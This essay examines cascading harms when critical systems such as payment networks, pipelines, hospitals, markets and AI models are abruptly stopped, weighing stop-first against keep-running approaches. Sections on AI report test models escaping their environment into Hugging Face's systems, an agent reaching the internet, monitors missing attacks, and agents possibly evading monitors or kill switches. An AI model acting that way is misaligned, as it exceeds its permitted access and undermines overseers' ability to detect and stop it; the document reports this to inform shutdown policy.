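# Cascading harms from abrupt freezes of critical economic infrastructure

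## What an abrupt freeze is and how harm spreads from it

When a payment network, a fuel pipeline or a widely used AI model misbehaves, its operator may have to choose between stopping it and letting it run. Stopping it cuts off everyone who depends on it, including people who have never heard of it, while letting it run allows the fault or the intruder to keep doing damage. The operator usually has to choose before knowing which would do more harm.

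An *abrupt freeze* stops a system that many others depend on without giving them enough warning to prepare. A maintenance weekend that a bank announces a month ahead does not count, because customers can pay their bills on the Friday. The *harm of letting it run* is the damage the system would have done if nobody had stopped it. This harm is very hard to measure, because a successful stop prevents anyone from observing it. If the danger turns out not to exist, the harm of letting the system run is zero and the stop is a *false alarm*, which still harms the people who depend on the system.

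*First-order harm* is loss to those who use the stopped system directly. *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System* (Kotidis and Schreft, 2023) uses confidential payment records to study one case, a multiday cyberattack on a company that ran core software for a number of banks. When the company found the intruder, it took its own systems offline to limit the damage. Its client banks could then no longer send payments in their usual way over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for transfers between banks. On the first day, they sent 33% fewer payments than banks that did not use the company, and the total value of those payments was 46% lower.

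Banks with no connection to the company then received less money than they normally would, and had to borrow or draw on their reserves. This is *second-order harm*, loss passed on to others through shortages, missed payments, panic or failed services. The reserves served as a *buffer*, meaning stock, cash or spare capacity that lets dependents carry on for a while after a stop. The *restart time*, from the decision to resume until service is back to normal for users, mattered too. The company had to clear its computers of malware before it could reconnect anyone, and many clients got their service back only on the last day. (Engineers sometimes count from a different point. In *Controlling Cascading Failure*, "first-order" refers to the knock-on effect in the next infrastructure along, which is second-order harm in the sense used for the banks.)

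### Four ways harm spreads

Harm can travel through physical inputs. A factory that loses a supplier uses up its stock of parts and then stops, and its customers start using up their own stocks. Carvalho, Nirei and colleagues (2020) traced this after the earthquake that struck Japan in March 2011, using records of who bought from whom across roughly half of the country's firms. The four worst-hit prefectures produced only 4.6% of national output, yet sales growth fell by 3.8 percentage points at firms with a supplier in the disaster area and by 2.8 points at those firms' customers. It also fell by 3.1 points at firms that sold to the disaster area.

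Carvalho and colleagues fitted an economic model to these data and estimated that the disaster reduced Japan's GDP growth by 0.47 percentage points in the following year. Without trade links between the disaster area and the rest of the country, the estimated reduction would have been 0.21 points. By this estimate, more than half of the national loss came from those links. The 0.21 figure is for a hypothetical economy, so it is less trustworthy than the sales figures, but both suggest that trade links spread the harm.

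Missed payments can spread harm faster, because most organisations pay their bills out of money they expect to receive. In the case that Kotidis and Schreft studied, smaller banks with thin reserves tended to turn to the Federal Reserve's discount window, which offers short-term loans. Larger banks borrowed from other banks, and the very largest drew on the extra reserves that regulators require them to hold. Each of those banks also had its own payments to make, so the shortfall could easily have spread to more banks, but it mostly did not. The Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open into the evening, and the banks that had run short used the extra hours to catch up.

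Unlike banks, doctors cannot borrow from the central bank when they run short of cash. Change Healthcare, the largest clearinghouse for medical claims in the United States, went offline in February 2024 after it found a ransomware gang in its systems, and many hospitals, practices and pharmacies could no longer bill insurers. The US Treasury's Office of Financial Research (2024) collected evidence of the effects. In a survey by the American Hospital Association, 94% of hospitals reported financial effects, and the American Medical Association found that 55% of doctors had used personal funds to cover their practice's expenses. A few providers closed or had to sell their businesses. Large hospitals, which typically hold four to ten months of cash, fared better. The rating agency S&P expected no material effect on the credit rating of Change Healthcare's parent company.

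People can also turn a survivable stop into a shortage by stocking up. In an invented town, 10,000 cars each burn 5 litres of fuel a day and have a half-full 50-litre tank. The town's filling stations hold 250,000 litres in total when the pipeline that supplies them stops. The cars burn 50,000 litres a day in total, so at the normal pace the stations can last five days without a delivery. But if every driver hears the news and tops up, each takes 25 litres and all 250,000 litres are gone at once. This is a *run*, a rush to withdraw or stock up that empties a buffer faster than normal use would.

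The town still has 500,000 litres of fuel, but all of it is now in car tanks. The drivers each have enough for ten days of driving. The shortage hurts whoever needs the pumps next, perhaps an ambulance crew that uses a tank a day or a delivery driver from out of town. If the pipeline restarts after three days, the run caused the whole shortage, because at the normal pace the stations would still have had 100,000 litres left. Yet each driver acted sensibly, since anyone who expects everyone else to fill up is better off getting there first.

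Britain had a run on fuel in September 2021 without any freeze to start it. According to S&P Global's *UK's road fuel sales drop back after panic buying drains pumps* (2021), news broke on 23 September that a small number of pumps had run dry because of a shortage of tanker drivers. Government figures in the trade magazine Forecourt Trader show that the average station sold 20,131 litres that day and 35,937 the next, while deliveries hardly changed, at 17,560 and 17,740 litres. Stocks fell from 32% of capacity to 15% in two days, and at one point up to two-thirds of sites were dry. Over the four weeks as a whole, though, sales averaged 17,780 litres a day, compared with 17,740 before the pandemic, so the run changed when motorists bought fuel but not how much they bought overall. The Jersey Evening Post cites an estimate by the AA, a motoring organisation, that it took 17 days for things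 to return to normal. Anyone who plans to stop a fuel system therefore has to account for panic buying after the announcement as well as the effects of the stop itself.

The last route is through shared services. When one hospital in a region can't treat its patients, they go to the others. In May 2021 ransomware disrupted a group of four San Diego hospitals for about four weeks. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* (Dameff, Tully and colleagues, 2023) reports on two nearby, uninfected emergency departments that belonged to a different group. Ambulance arrivals there rose by 35%. The median wait for a treatment room rose from 21 minutes to 31, and the number of patients who left before a clinician saw them rose from 158 to 360. Confirmed strokes rose from 22 to 47, but the time to a brain scan did not lengthen, so staff seem to have protected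 the most urgent cases from delay.

The study has no unaffected region to compare with. Daily visits were still about 10% above their starting level after the neighbour had recovered, so some of the increase probably had another cause.

Services can also fail because they lose something nobody thought of as vital. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, a 2026 review, describes an attack on a hospital in Dax, France, that knocked out the digital tracking of sterilised equipment. Staff could not verify that the equipment was safe, so the hospital cancelled operations.

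### Length, breadth and substitutes

A freeze that lasts twice as long can do far more than twice the harm, because dependents lose little until their buffers run out and then bear the full loss. Buffers also run out at very different times. Georgia Tech estimated in 2026 how many days would pass before various goods ran short, and its central estimates included 32 days for refined fuels in California, 57 for diesel in the United States and 157 for jet fuel in Europe. The ranges were wide (24 to 61 days for California), which makes it hard to end a freeze just before the harm begins.

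Restarting lengthens a freeze, sometimes by more than the operator expects. Change Healthcare was still restoring some services at the end of August 2024, six months after it went offline. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) halted its UK factories for five weeks from 1 September 2025 after a cyberattack, and according to The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed*, full recovery would take until January 2026. During the halt, JLR told suppliers in its *Statement on Cyber Incident* (2025) that production would not resume before 1 October, while it worked out a phased restart. A date like that helps a supplier decide whether to send staff home.

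A freeze does more harm when it hits many dependents at once, because they normally rescue one another. A bank that runs short can borrow from another bank, but not if both are short. The attack on the bank-software company disrupted only 0.32% of all Fedwire payments on its worst day, partly because the company's clients did not include the largest banks. Ten banks account for 60% of Fedwire payments, and a freeze at one of them would disrupt more. Networks in which a few members hold most of the connections tolerate random failures but collapse when they lose those hubs. *Agent-Based Disruption Simulation on an Edge-Level Product-Annotated Supply Network* (2026) applies this result from network physics to carmakers' supply chains. The damage also depends on the condition of the other institutions. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025) estimated that an attack on one of the five largest US banks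 would have done about 50% more damage in February and March 2020, as the pandemic took hold, than in the rest of that year.

Substitutes can prevent much of the harm from a freeze if they exist beforehand. The banks cut off from their software company had slower, more manual ways to reach Fedwire. Kotidis and Schreft calculate that without these fallbacks, the disrupted share of payments on the first day would have been 0.7%, more than double the actual figure. Switching was still slow because the fallback methods required staff with prior authorisation. Change Healthcare had exclusivity clauses in its contracts with more than a third of its clients. It waived the clauses during the outage, but by then a client had to arrange a new clearinghouse during a cash crisis.

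*The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) argues from Germany's loss of Russian gas that market economies adapt much better than people expect. But Germany had months to adapt, and an abrupt freeze gives dependents no such time.

### What freezes with different causes can teach

Few recorded freezes come from someone deliberately switching off a dangerous machine. Most of the evidence comes from stops that happened for other reasons, so interpreting it requires some care.

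The nearest match is a precautionary stop, in which an operator shuts down a system that still works, or mostly works, for fear of what will happen if it stays on. Colonial Pipeline did this with its American fuel line in 2021, as did Change Healthcare and the bank-software company. These cases show how operators decide under pressure and who suffers afterwards, but not what the intruder would have done if the system had stayed on. Kotidis and Schreft remark in a footnote that going offline can be more disruptive than the attacker's presence in the system. Shutting down may still be the right decision, since an attacker left alone might have gone on to do worse.

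In a policy freeze, such as India's withdrawal of most of its banknotes in 2016, a government chooses when the freeze begins. These cases are good evidence of the harm a deliberate stop causes, because no intruder or equipment failure is causing harm at the same time. But the government could have waited, so they are much weaker evidence about decisions made in a hurry.

Accidents are best for measuring how harm spreads. The Japanese earthquake hit firms because of their location, not because they were badly run, so it is fair to compare firms close to the damage in the supply chain with those further away. But the earthquake also destroyed factories, which a deliberate stop would not do. A software failure, like the one that disrupted Bank of New York's access to Fedwire in 1985, is closer to a deliberate stop because it leaves physical facilities intact.

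Attacks tend towards the worst case because attackers can choose both the target and the timing. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) cost Britain an estimated £1.9 billion and affected about 5,000 businesses, with JLR bearing over half the cost. Victims often shut down their own systems as a precaution, so a single total like £1.9 billion combines the damage the attackers did with the cost of the shutdown.

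War produces the longest and broadest freezes. The International Energy Agency's *Sheltering From Oil Shocks* (2026) reports that the conflict in the Middle East cut the flow of oil through the Strait of Hormuz from about 20 million barrels a day to almost nothing, the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market. The agency responded by releasing a record 400 million barrels from emergency stocks, which equals 20 days of the lost flow. Its head, Fatih Birol, said the only real cure was to reopen the strait (Fortune, 2026). The second-order harm spread well beyond shipping. Arab News' *Iran war's energy impact forces world to pay up, cut consumption* reports that Bangladesh closed its universities and Sri Lanka rationed fuel.

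The war is the best available guide to what happens when a freeze outlasts its buffers. It probably did more harm than a deliberate stop would, because the fighting also damaged energy plants and no single operator could order a restart. Months passed before the United States and Iran agreed to reopen the strait, a deal the IEA called a crucial breakthrough.

### Four views on when to stop

People disagree about what an operator should do. Some hold that an operator in doubt should stop first, because a stopped system can be restarted, while some harms are permanent. Others would keep a vital system running, in a reduced but safe form if necessary, because the people who depend on it may not withstand an interruption. Others take a middle position and favour stopping in stages that everyone has prepared for, from slowing the system down to shutting it off, depending on the danger. A fourth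 view is that AI agents should be given an impact penalty, a deduction from their reward for changing the world too much, so that they consider the disruption their actions would cause, including the disruption from a sudden stop.

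## The case for stopping first

People who favour stopping first put the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a suspect system running. They think an operator who sees signs of danger and can't explain them should stop the system, find the cause and then restart. The operator shouldn't have to prove the danger or ask a superior for permission before stopping it.

Industrial companies have let workers halt operations over suspected problems for decades. On Toyota's assembly lines, a worker who spots a defect pulls a cord to call a team leader, and the line halts unless they fix the problem before the car leaves that work station. Many energy and construction firms give every employee "stop-work authority", a standing permission to halt a job that looks unsafe. Colonial Pipeline's staff had it when ransomware struck the company in 2021. Without that permission, a junior employee would expect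 blame for halting an expensive operation over a false alarm.

Nuclear engineers let a reactor's protection system shut it down without waiting for an operator. In this shutdown, called a reactor trip, control rods drop into the core when pressure, temperature or another reading crosses a set limit, and they end the chain reaction within seconds. In a common design, electromagnets hold the rods up, so a loss of power to the magnets also drops them. To limit false alarms, designers often install four separate sensor channels and require at least two to show a reading past the limit before the rods drop.

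Stopping first works only if the stopped state is safe. Shutting down a reactor doesn't make it safe by itself, because the fuel keeps producing heat. At Fukushima in March 2011, the running reactors shut down automatically, as designed, when the earthquake struck, but three cores melted after the tsunami knocked out the power for cooling.

### Why not wait for proof

The first argument for stopping is that a fault can keep causing losses while engineers look for its cause. If a fault costs a company $1 million a minute and its engineers need 40 minutes to find the cause, leaving the system on during the search costs $40 million. If they switch it off first, they can usually still investigate, and the company pays only for the outage. Some faults appear only while a system is running, but engineers can often reproduce those on a test copy.

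The operator also can't see how far the trouble has spread. An intruder hides, and a software fault may have reached machines that nobody has checked. An operator who judges by the visible damage will therefore tend to underestimate the danger, especially in the first minutes, when stopping would prevent the most harm.

An unnecessary stop is also easier to undo than the harm a stop could prevent. An operator can restart a healthy system but cannot undo a data theft or a death. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a reversible stop. The company paused access to an internal model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught, then added monitoring and restored limited access. AI developers worry most about *loss of control*, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult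 or impossible. If that is a real possibility, losing a few days of work is a small harm by comparison.

The assumption that a stop can be undone is the weakest step in this argument when many others depend on the system. The operator can restart the system, but those who depend on it may not be able to recover from the harm the stop caused. For example, some medical practices that closed while Change Healthcare was offline did not reopen after its service returned.

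Requiring proof of a serious fault before a stop tends to delay the stop until it is too late, because the best proof is often the damage itself. The person deciding also has reasons to wait, because a stop does immediate harm and everyone knows who ordered it, while the harm of letting the system run is still only a possibility. Supporters of stopping first accept that many of their stops will be false alarms. How many they should accept depends on how much harm a stop does compared with the damage it might prevent.

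### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unwanted orders into the market over 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million a minute. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order against the firm, explains how this happened and why it went on so long.

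The fault was in a router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 engineers moved the counter Power Peg used to determine when an order was complete, and nobody retested the function. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's old on-switch. A technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers, and no second person checked the work.

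When the market opened, 212 customer orders went through that server and activated Power Peg, which kept trading because it had no working counter. It made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and about $3.15 billion of bets against other shares. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of all trading and the price moved by over 10%, so some other investors bought or sold at much worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some at better ones.

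Knight's systems sent staff 97 automated emails about a Power Peg error before the market opened, but the firm had not designed those messages as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. At the opening, senior employees saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit was not connected to the router, so exceeding it did not block any orders. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The account also collected trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where these trades came from.

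Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it from the market. Its engineers tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they reasonably suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly, which made matters worse by activating Power Peg on those servers too. Disconnecting the router would have worked whatever the cause, which is perhaps the best practical argument for stopping before diagnosing.

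One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit, but the router had no such stop. By July 2013 Knight had merged with another trading firm, GETCO.

Knight is an easy case for stopping first, though. Its customers could have sent their orders to other brokers, so an hour offline would probably have cost very little compared with $460 million. The case is much weaker evidence for stopping first when a system has no substitute. It is also unusual in that nobody stopped the system in time, which is why the harm of letting it run is on record.

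### Circuit breakers in the stock market

Stock exchanges apply the same idea to a whole market. A *circuit breaker* is a preset halt that triggers automatically at a threshold and is meant to reset quickly. US exchanges adopted theirs after the crash of October 1987, when the Dow Jones index lost almost 23% in one day. A pause gives buyers time to notice that prices are low, brokers time to collect money their customers owe, and everyone time to check whether an alarming rumour is true.

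US trading halts currently depend on how far the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen since the previous day's close. A fall of 7% or 13% halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. If the index closed at 7,000 on Monday, the halts on Tuesday would come at 6,510, 6,090 and 5,600. After 3:25 in the afternoon only the 20% threshold applies, since a short halt so near the 4:00 close would do little. Each halt covers every US stock exchange, so sellers cannot move to another one.

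An automatic halt triggers only when the measure it tracks crosses a threshold. The market-wide breaker did not stop Knight's software, because the index as a whole barely moved that day.

The main objection is that a known threshold for halting trading can cause the selling it is meant to stop. An investor who expects a halt at 5% and sees the market down 4% may sell immediately for fear of being unable to sell later. If enough investors do this, they push the market through the threshold. Economists call this the magnet effect. It closely resembles a run on petrol stations, where drivers fill up because they fear others will.

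China seemed to show this in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker took effect on 4 January, the first trading day of the year. It halted trading for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index moved 5% in either direction, and closed the market for the day at 7%. The index fell 5% that day, and within minutes of trading resuming, the fall had reached 7%. On 7 January the first halt came less than 15 minutes after the opening. When trading resumed, the fall reached 7% in only a minute or two, and the market closed before 10 a.m. The regulator suspended the breaker that evening, after four days of use, and acknowledged a magnet effect.

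Defenders of circuit breakers reply that China set the thresholds badly. Chinese shares were so volatile that a 5% fall was not rare, as the previous summer had shown. The pause and the full closure were only two percentage points apart, so anyone who still wanted to sell after the pause had to hurry.

American experience supports this reply. In October 1997 the US thresholds for halting trading were still fixed numbers of points on the Dow, and the index had risen so much that they amounted to falls of only about 4.5% and 7%. On 27 October the market hit the first threshold, paused for half an hour, and hit the second about 25 minutes after reopening. Regulators then replaced the point thresholds with much larger percentage falls.

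Under the present thresholds, the 7% halt triggered on four days in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The market never fell as far as the second threshold, 13%, but it closed down 9.5% on one of those days and 12% on another. If the second threshold had been only two points beyond the first, as in China, the market would have shut for the rest of the day both times.

Studies disagree about how serious the magnet effect is. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen, Petukhov and colleagues used a mathematical model of a market to show that a breaker lowered prices, made them more volatile, and made a market close to the threshold more likely to hit it. Investors in the model cut their risky positions because they know they won't be able to adjust them during a halt, not because they panic. Goldstein and Kavajecz (2004) found in trading records from October 1997 that traders had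 hurried to trade before the halt. But a working group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts of March 2020 and concluded that they had calmed the market without causing harm. Some of the group's members run the mechanism it was judging, but the market didn't halt a second time on any of the four days, which counts in favour of the group's conclusion.

None of this evidence is very strong. Market-wide halts are rare and happen on days when people have other reasons to sell. Chinese shares kept falling for weeks after the regulator removed the circuit breaker, so the breaker can't have been the only cause. The magnet effect is probably real, but it is probably much smaller when thresholds are far from ordinary price movements and from each other.

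The objection also has limits outside finance, because it applies only where people can see a stop coming and gain by acting before it. A reactor doesn't speed up because an automatic shutdown is near, and neither did Knight's router. An AI agent might fall in between if it can work out what its monitors look for and avoid it.

### OpenAI's plans for automatic shutdown

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. OpenAI admits in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had missed earlier signs. In late May, one of its teams had seen an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, get forbidden internet access. When a related problem caused an outage in early July, the people leading the response didn't realise how far the problem went.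 They repaired what they had found and the tests resumed. The models were inside Hugging Face's systems about a week later, and OpenAI did not trace them from its security alerts until 19 July.

OpenAI responded to the break-in with software that monitors its models' written reasoning and pages staff when it finds something dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI calculates that this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It says its end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", with milder responses for milder problems.

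OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes work under way on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff don't answer, and on tools to halt every test of a given type at once. The company also promised to settle who may order a stop and who may approve a restart, a question Knight had left open.

The new arrangements soon failed in practice. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent reached the internet from a training environment on 20 September. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent's first successful message to an outside chatbot, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. Detection was quick, but a 30-minute rule is of little use if nobody enforces it when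 the automatic stop fails.

OpenAI has also built a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system goes down, the models' output stops too, much as a reactor's control rods fall when their magnets lose power. The 35 seconds don't include the time it takes to notice a problem and decide to intervene.

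Noticing a danger may be the harder part. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports that Anthropic, another AI developer, tested the monitor for its model Claude Opus 4.6 by running it ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught 8 of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. The model is an older one and Anthropic designed the attacks to be difficult, but an automatic shutdown cannot respond to a danger that its monitor misses.

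Even a developer that notices in time cannot turn off a large model with a single switch. Large models run in many data centres, which engineers build so that no single failure stops the service, and Stan notes that the developer may not control all of them. Lawmakers have still proposed requiring a working off switch, in the AI Kill Switch Act and other bills. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, suggested in 2024 that advanced AI chips should run only with a valid authorisation. Axios adds that existing versions of this technology would need to be made harder to bypass.

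The July incident also gives some idea of what an AI developer loses by stopping first. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for the company's newest models. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold in mid-August. Engineers had to check paused research jobs one at a time before restarting them, so restarting took far longer than stopping. The new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. After the September incident, the company paused all training, testing and tool use of its most capable models.

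OpenAI called the cost of stopping its own research great, but it made that decision itself and bore most of the cost. If a developer abruptly stopped a model that hospitals or banks rely on, much of the harm would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

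## The case for keeping the system running

People who favor keeping a vital system running are concerned first with those who depend on it. They accept that a fault may be dangerous, but argue that some services cannot be stopped safely, so a shutdown replaces a possible harm with a certain one. They want the operator to isolate the fault and keep at least a reduced service running during repairs. Central bankers came to this view through dealing with bank panics, and aircraft engineers through working on flight controls. Critics of AI kill switches, which are built-in means of shutting down an AI system, have recently made a related argument.

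### Lending in a panic

A bank lends out most of the money its customers deposit, so even a healthy bank can't repay everyone at once. If customers fear that it will stop paying, they withdraw their money, and the withdrawals can force it to stop. During a panic, a *lender of last resort*, usually a central bank, lends to sound institutions when nobody else will.

Walter Bagehot, editor of The Economist, made the classic case for a lender of last resort in *Lombard Street* (1873). The economist Perry Mehrling points out that historians regard him more as the idea's populariser than its inventor. Bagehot's main example was the London panic of 1866, which began when Overend and Gurney, the most trusted private firm in England, suddenly stopped paying. The Bank of England held almost all the country's spare cash, with £5.8 million in reserve. It lent £13 million of new money within days and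 £45 million within three months. At the worst point, a new borrower could not raise £50,000 anywhere else, even against government bonds.

Bagehot argued that refusing to lend would have ruined the Bank of England, though some influential people thought it would have protected the Bank. Merchants repaid their old loans with new ones, so if the Bank had stopped lending, it would have been left with unpaid bills instead of cash. Other banks kept their reserves at the Bank, and they would have withdrawn them before they failed.

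Cheques would have failed too. In normal times, a merchant who is owed £50,000 accepts a cheque, and the banks settle it among themselves that afternoon. In a panic he demands banknotes. If the debtor can't get them, the merchant can't pay his own creditors, who then can't pay theirs.

Bagehot concluded that the Bank of England should lend "quickly, freely, and readily" to anyone who offered good security. It should charge a very high interest rate from early in the panic to deter people borrowing only as a precaution. But it should lend sound borrowers as much as they asked for, because news of a single refusal would cross the money market in half an hour. He thought it could safely turn away borrowers with bad security, because they were few and would keep quiet for fear of exposure.

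His rule therefore keeps the payment system going without saving every firm in it. It also assumes that the lender can tell a sound borrower from an unsound one within hours, and that unsound ones are rare.

### September 2008

Former US Treasury Secretary Lawrence Summers named Bagehot when an interviewer asked him what in economics had helped him understand the 2008 financial crisis (DeLong, 2012, *This Time, It Is Not Different*). The investment bank Lehman Brothers had filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008. Officials later said that Lehman lacked the security for a loan large enough to save it, while the economist Laurence Ball has argued that it had plenty. That experts still disagree years later suggests that Bagehot's test of whether a borrower has good security is very hard to apply over a weekend.

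Lehman's failure spread through money-market funds, which then held about $3.6 trillion. These funds put investors' cash into short-term debt and let them withdraw it at any time, normally at $1 a share. *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises* (McCabe, 2010) describes how one of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's debt. On 16 September it announced that its shares had fallen below $1, and investors began to pull out of other funds.

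Investors had reason to cash in quickly because funds rounded their share price to the nearest cent. Suppose a fund has 1,000 shares and assets worth $996. Each share is worth 99.6 cents, which rounds to $1, so the fund pays $1 per share. If investors cash in 500 shares, they take $500 and leave $496 for the other 500, which are now worth 99.2 cents each. The price drops to 99 cents, and the investors who stayed bear the whole $4 loss.

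Funds that lent mainly to private borrowers lost $450 billion to withdrawals in four weeks, or 21% of their assets. Most of this was institutional money. Funds for institutions lost 30% of their assets, compared with 5% at funds for ordinary savers. To pay departing investors, managers sold assets into a market with few buyers and cut lending to companies. McCabe mentions one fund that reportedly held no Lehman debt but still had to close because selling its assets in that market would have caused losses.

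On 19 September the US Treasury announced that it would guarantee the funds. *United States*, the New Bagehot Project's case study of the guarantee, reports that the Treasury set aside $50 billion, less than 2% of the $3.2 trillion of investments it ended up backing. The guarantee covered only money already in the funds that day, so it gave nobody a reason to move deposits out of a bank. A fund that made a claim had to close, which pushed parent companies to cover losses themselves. The government had expected to lose $2.5 billion, but it paid no claims and collected $1.2 billion in fees.

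The run slowed after the announcement, and McNamara (2016) reports in *Temporary Guarantee Program for Money Market Funds* that mass withdrawals had almost ended by the end of October. It is less clear how much the guarantee contributed, because the Federal Reserve announced support for the funds on the same day and almost a fifth of all funds got help from their parent companies in September and October. Still, the guarantee probably did a lot to stop the run without the Treasury paying any claims, which fits Bagehot's view that fear of a refusal drives a panic. The Treasury ignored his advice to charge a high price, though, and a congressional panel found that its fees were lower than a private insurer's would have been.

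### Aircraft controls that have to keep working

An airliner's flight controls cannot be shut down for safety in flight the way a reactor can, because the pilots need to steer until the aircraft is on the ground. Engineers therefore make these controls *fail-operational*, meaning that they keep providing a safe minimum of service after a fault. For automatic landing, Law Insider's *Fail-operational flight control system definition* requires the system to be able to complete the landing if something fails below a set height.

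Some aircraft controls can safely be shut off, while others must keep working. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, compares two generations of electronic controls at Airbus. On the A310, electronics moved only the flaps, slats and spoilers, which adjust lift and drag. Losing them meant a tolerable increase in the crew's work, but letting them move by themselves could have been catastrophic, so off was the safe state. From the A320 onwards, electronics controlled all the steering surfaces, so the engineers had to keep the system available "under all circumstances".

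Airbus keeps flight controls working through computer failures by using spare computers that check themselves. Each computer has one channel that issues commands and another that monitors them. If the two disagree significantly, the computer disconnects itself and a standby takes over almost instantly. Four computers can control the pitch of an A340-600, and any one of them is enough. Three would have met the safety target, but the fourth lets the plane take off with one already broken.

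In this design, the faulty computer stops first and the aircraft keeps flying. An operator can combine the two policies this way if a spare is ready and the fault hasn't reached it.

Identical spares may share a fault, so Airbus uses two types of computer with different processors and software. Traverse and colleagues report two flights on which this helped. On an A320, the air conditioning failed and the heat knocked out both computers of one type. On an A340, an unusual failure in one component temporarily disabled all three main computers.

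As more parts fail, the controls fall back to simpler modes. SKYbrary's *Flight Control Laws* describes these modes for the Airbus A330. In "normal law", the computers prevent the pilot from stalling the aircraft or banking it beyond 67 degrees. In "alternate law", some of these protections are lost, and a stall warning replaces automatic stall prevention. In "direct law", the control surfaces follow the stick, and the autopilot and all the protections are gone. If that fails too, the crew can hold the aircraft level with mechanical controls while they reset the computers.

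Reduced modes demand more from crews just when they are busiest, and a fallback that people rarely use can be dangerous even if the equipment works as intended. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France A330 over the Atlantic. The autopilot disconnected, the controls switched to a reduced mode called alternate law, and the crew stalled the aircraft, killing all 228 people on board.

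The Boeing 777 has an off switch for its main flight computers. Pilots can use it safely because their commands then go straight to the units that move the control surfaces.

### The argument against AI kill switches

In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown in consultation with two other senior officials.

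CyberScoop's opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* calls the kill switch a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that attackers would try to exploit. Companies are building AI agents into banking, power grids and water systems, so an attacker who gained control of the switch could freeze many services at once without breaking into each of them. Derek Bambauer and Thinh Nguyen argue in the Washington Examiner's *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) that the switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure without fixing the problem. They favor rigorous testing, security by design and resilience instead.

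An official could also do the damage by mistake. In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use such a switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. These details matter because a false alarm at a developer whose model runs in thousands of hospitals would stop work in all of them.

The CyberScoop piece cites the Clipper Chip as a precedent. This was a 1993 encryption chip with built-in access for the US government. The next year, the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users encrypt their messages while defeating that access. The piece wrongly says the flaw let unauthorised parties exploit the access. The precedent is therefore a better warning that a mandatory control may fail when the government needs it than that outsiders will seize it. A capable AI system might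 likewise find a way round its switch.

The switch is also less new than the word "backdoor" suggests. AI developers can already stop their own models, as OpenAI does on its research computers. The bill would make that ability compulsory and add an outside authority whose orders an attacker might forge. This adds some risk, but much less than creating a way in where none existed.

One of the critics' worries does apply to OpenAI's stopping system, which halts the models' output if the system itself fails. This is a sensible precaution on research computers, but if a hospital's AI model worked the same way, a fault in the stopping system would cause an abrupt freeze.

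Supporters of the bill reply that governments will stop AI systems anyway, and will do it badly without preparation. Lieu points to June 2026, when the US government used export controls to get two Anthropic models taken offline, and says, "Emergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure." Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, add that a switch might disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and advise looking for the least disruptive option that would halt the incident. Having narrow options answers much of the worry about mistakes, since wrongly disconnecting one chip would do little harm, but it helps less against an attacker, who would choose the broadest switch available.

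### What continued service can hide

A service that never stops can hide serious problems. In August 2007, a year before Lehman failed, many money-market funds lost money on debt linked to risky mortgages. Their parent companies covered the losses at at least 44 funds, and investors lost nothing. McCabe shows that investors then put in more money, and the funds that lent to private borrowers grew by 24% in a year.

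The Reserve Primary Fund, which had been cautious for decades, began buying riskier debt in the summer of 2007, including Lehman's. This let it pay investors more, and its assets more than tripled. When Lehman failed, the fund's parent company could not afford a rescue. The help in 2007 had prevented a run, but it had also led investors to ignore the risk, which made the run of 2008 larger.

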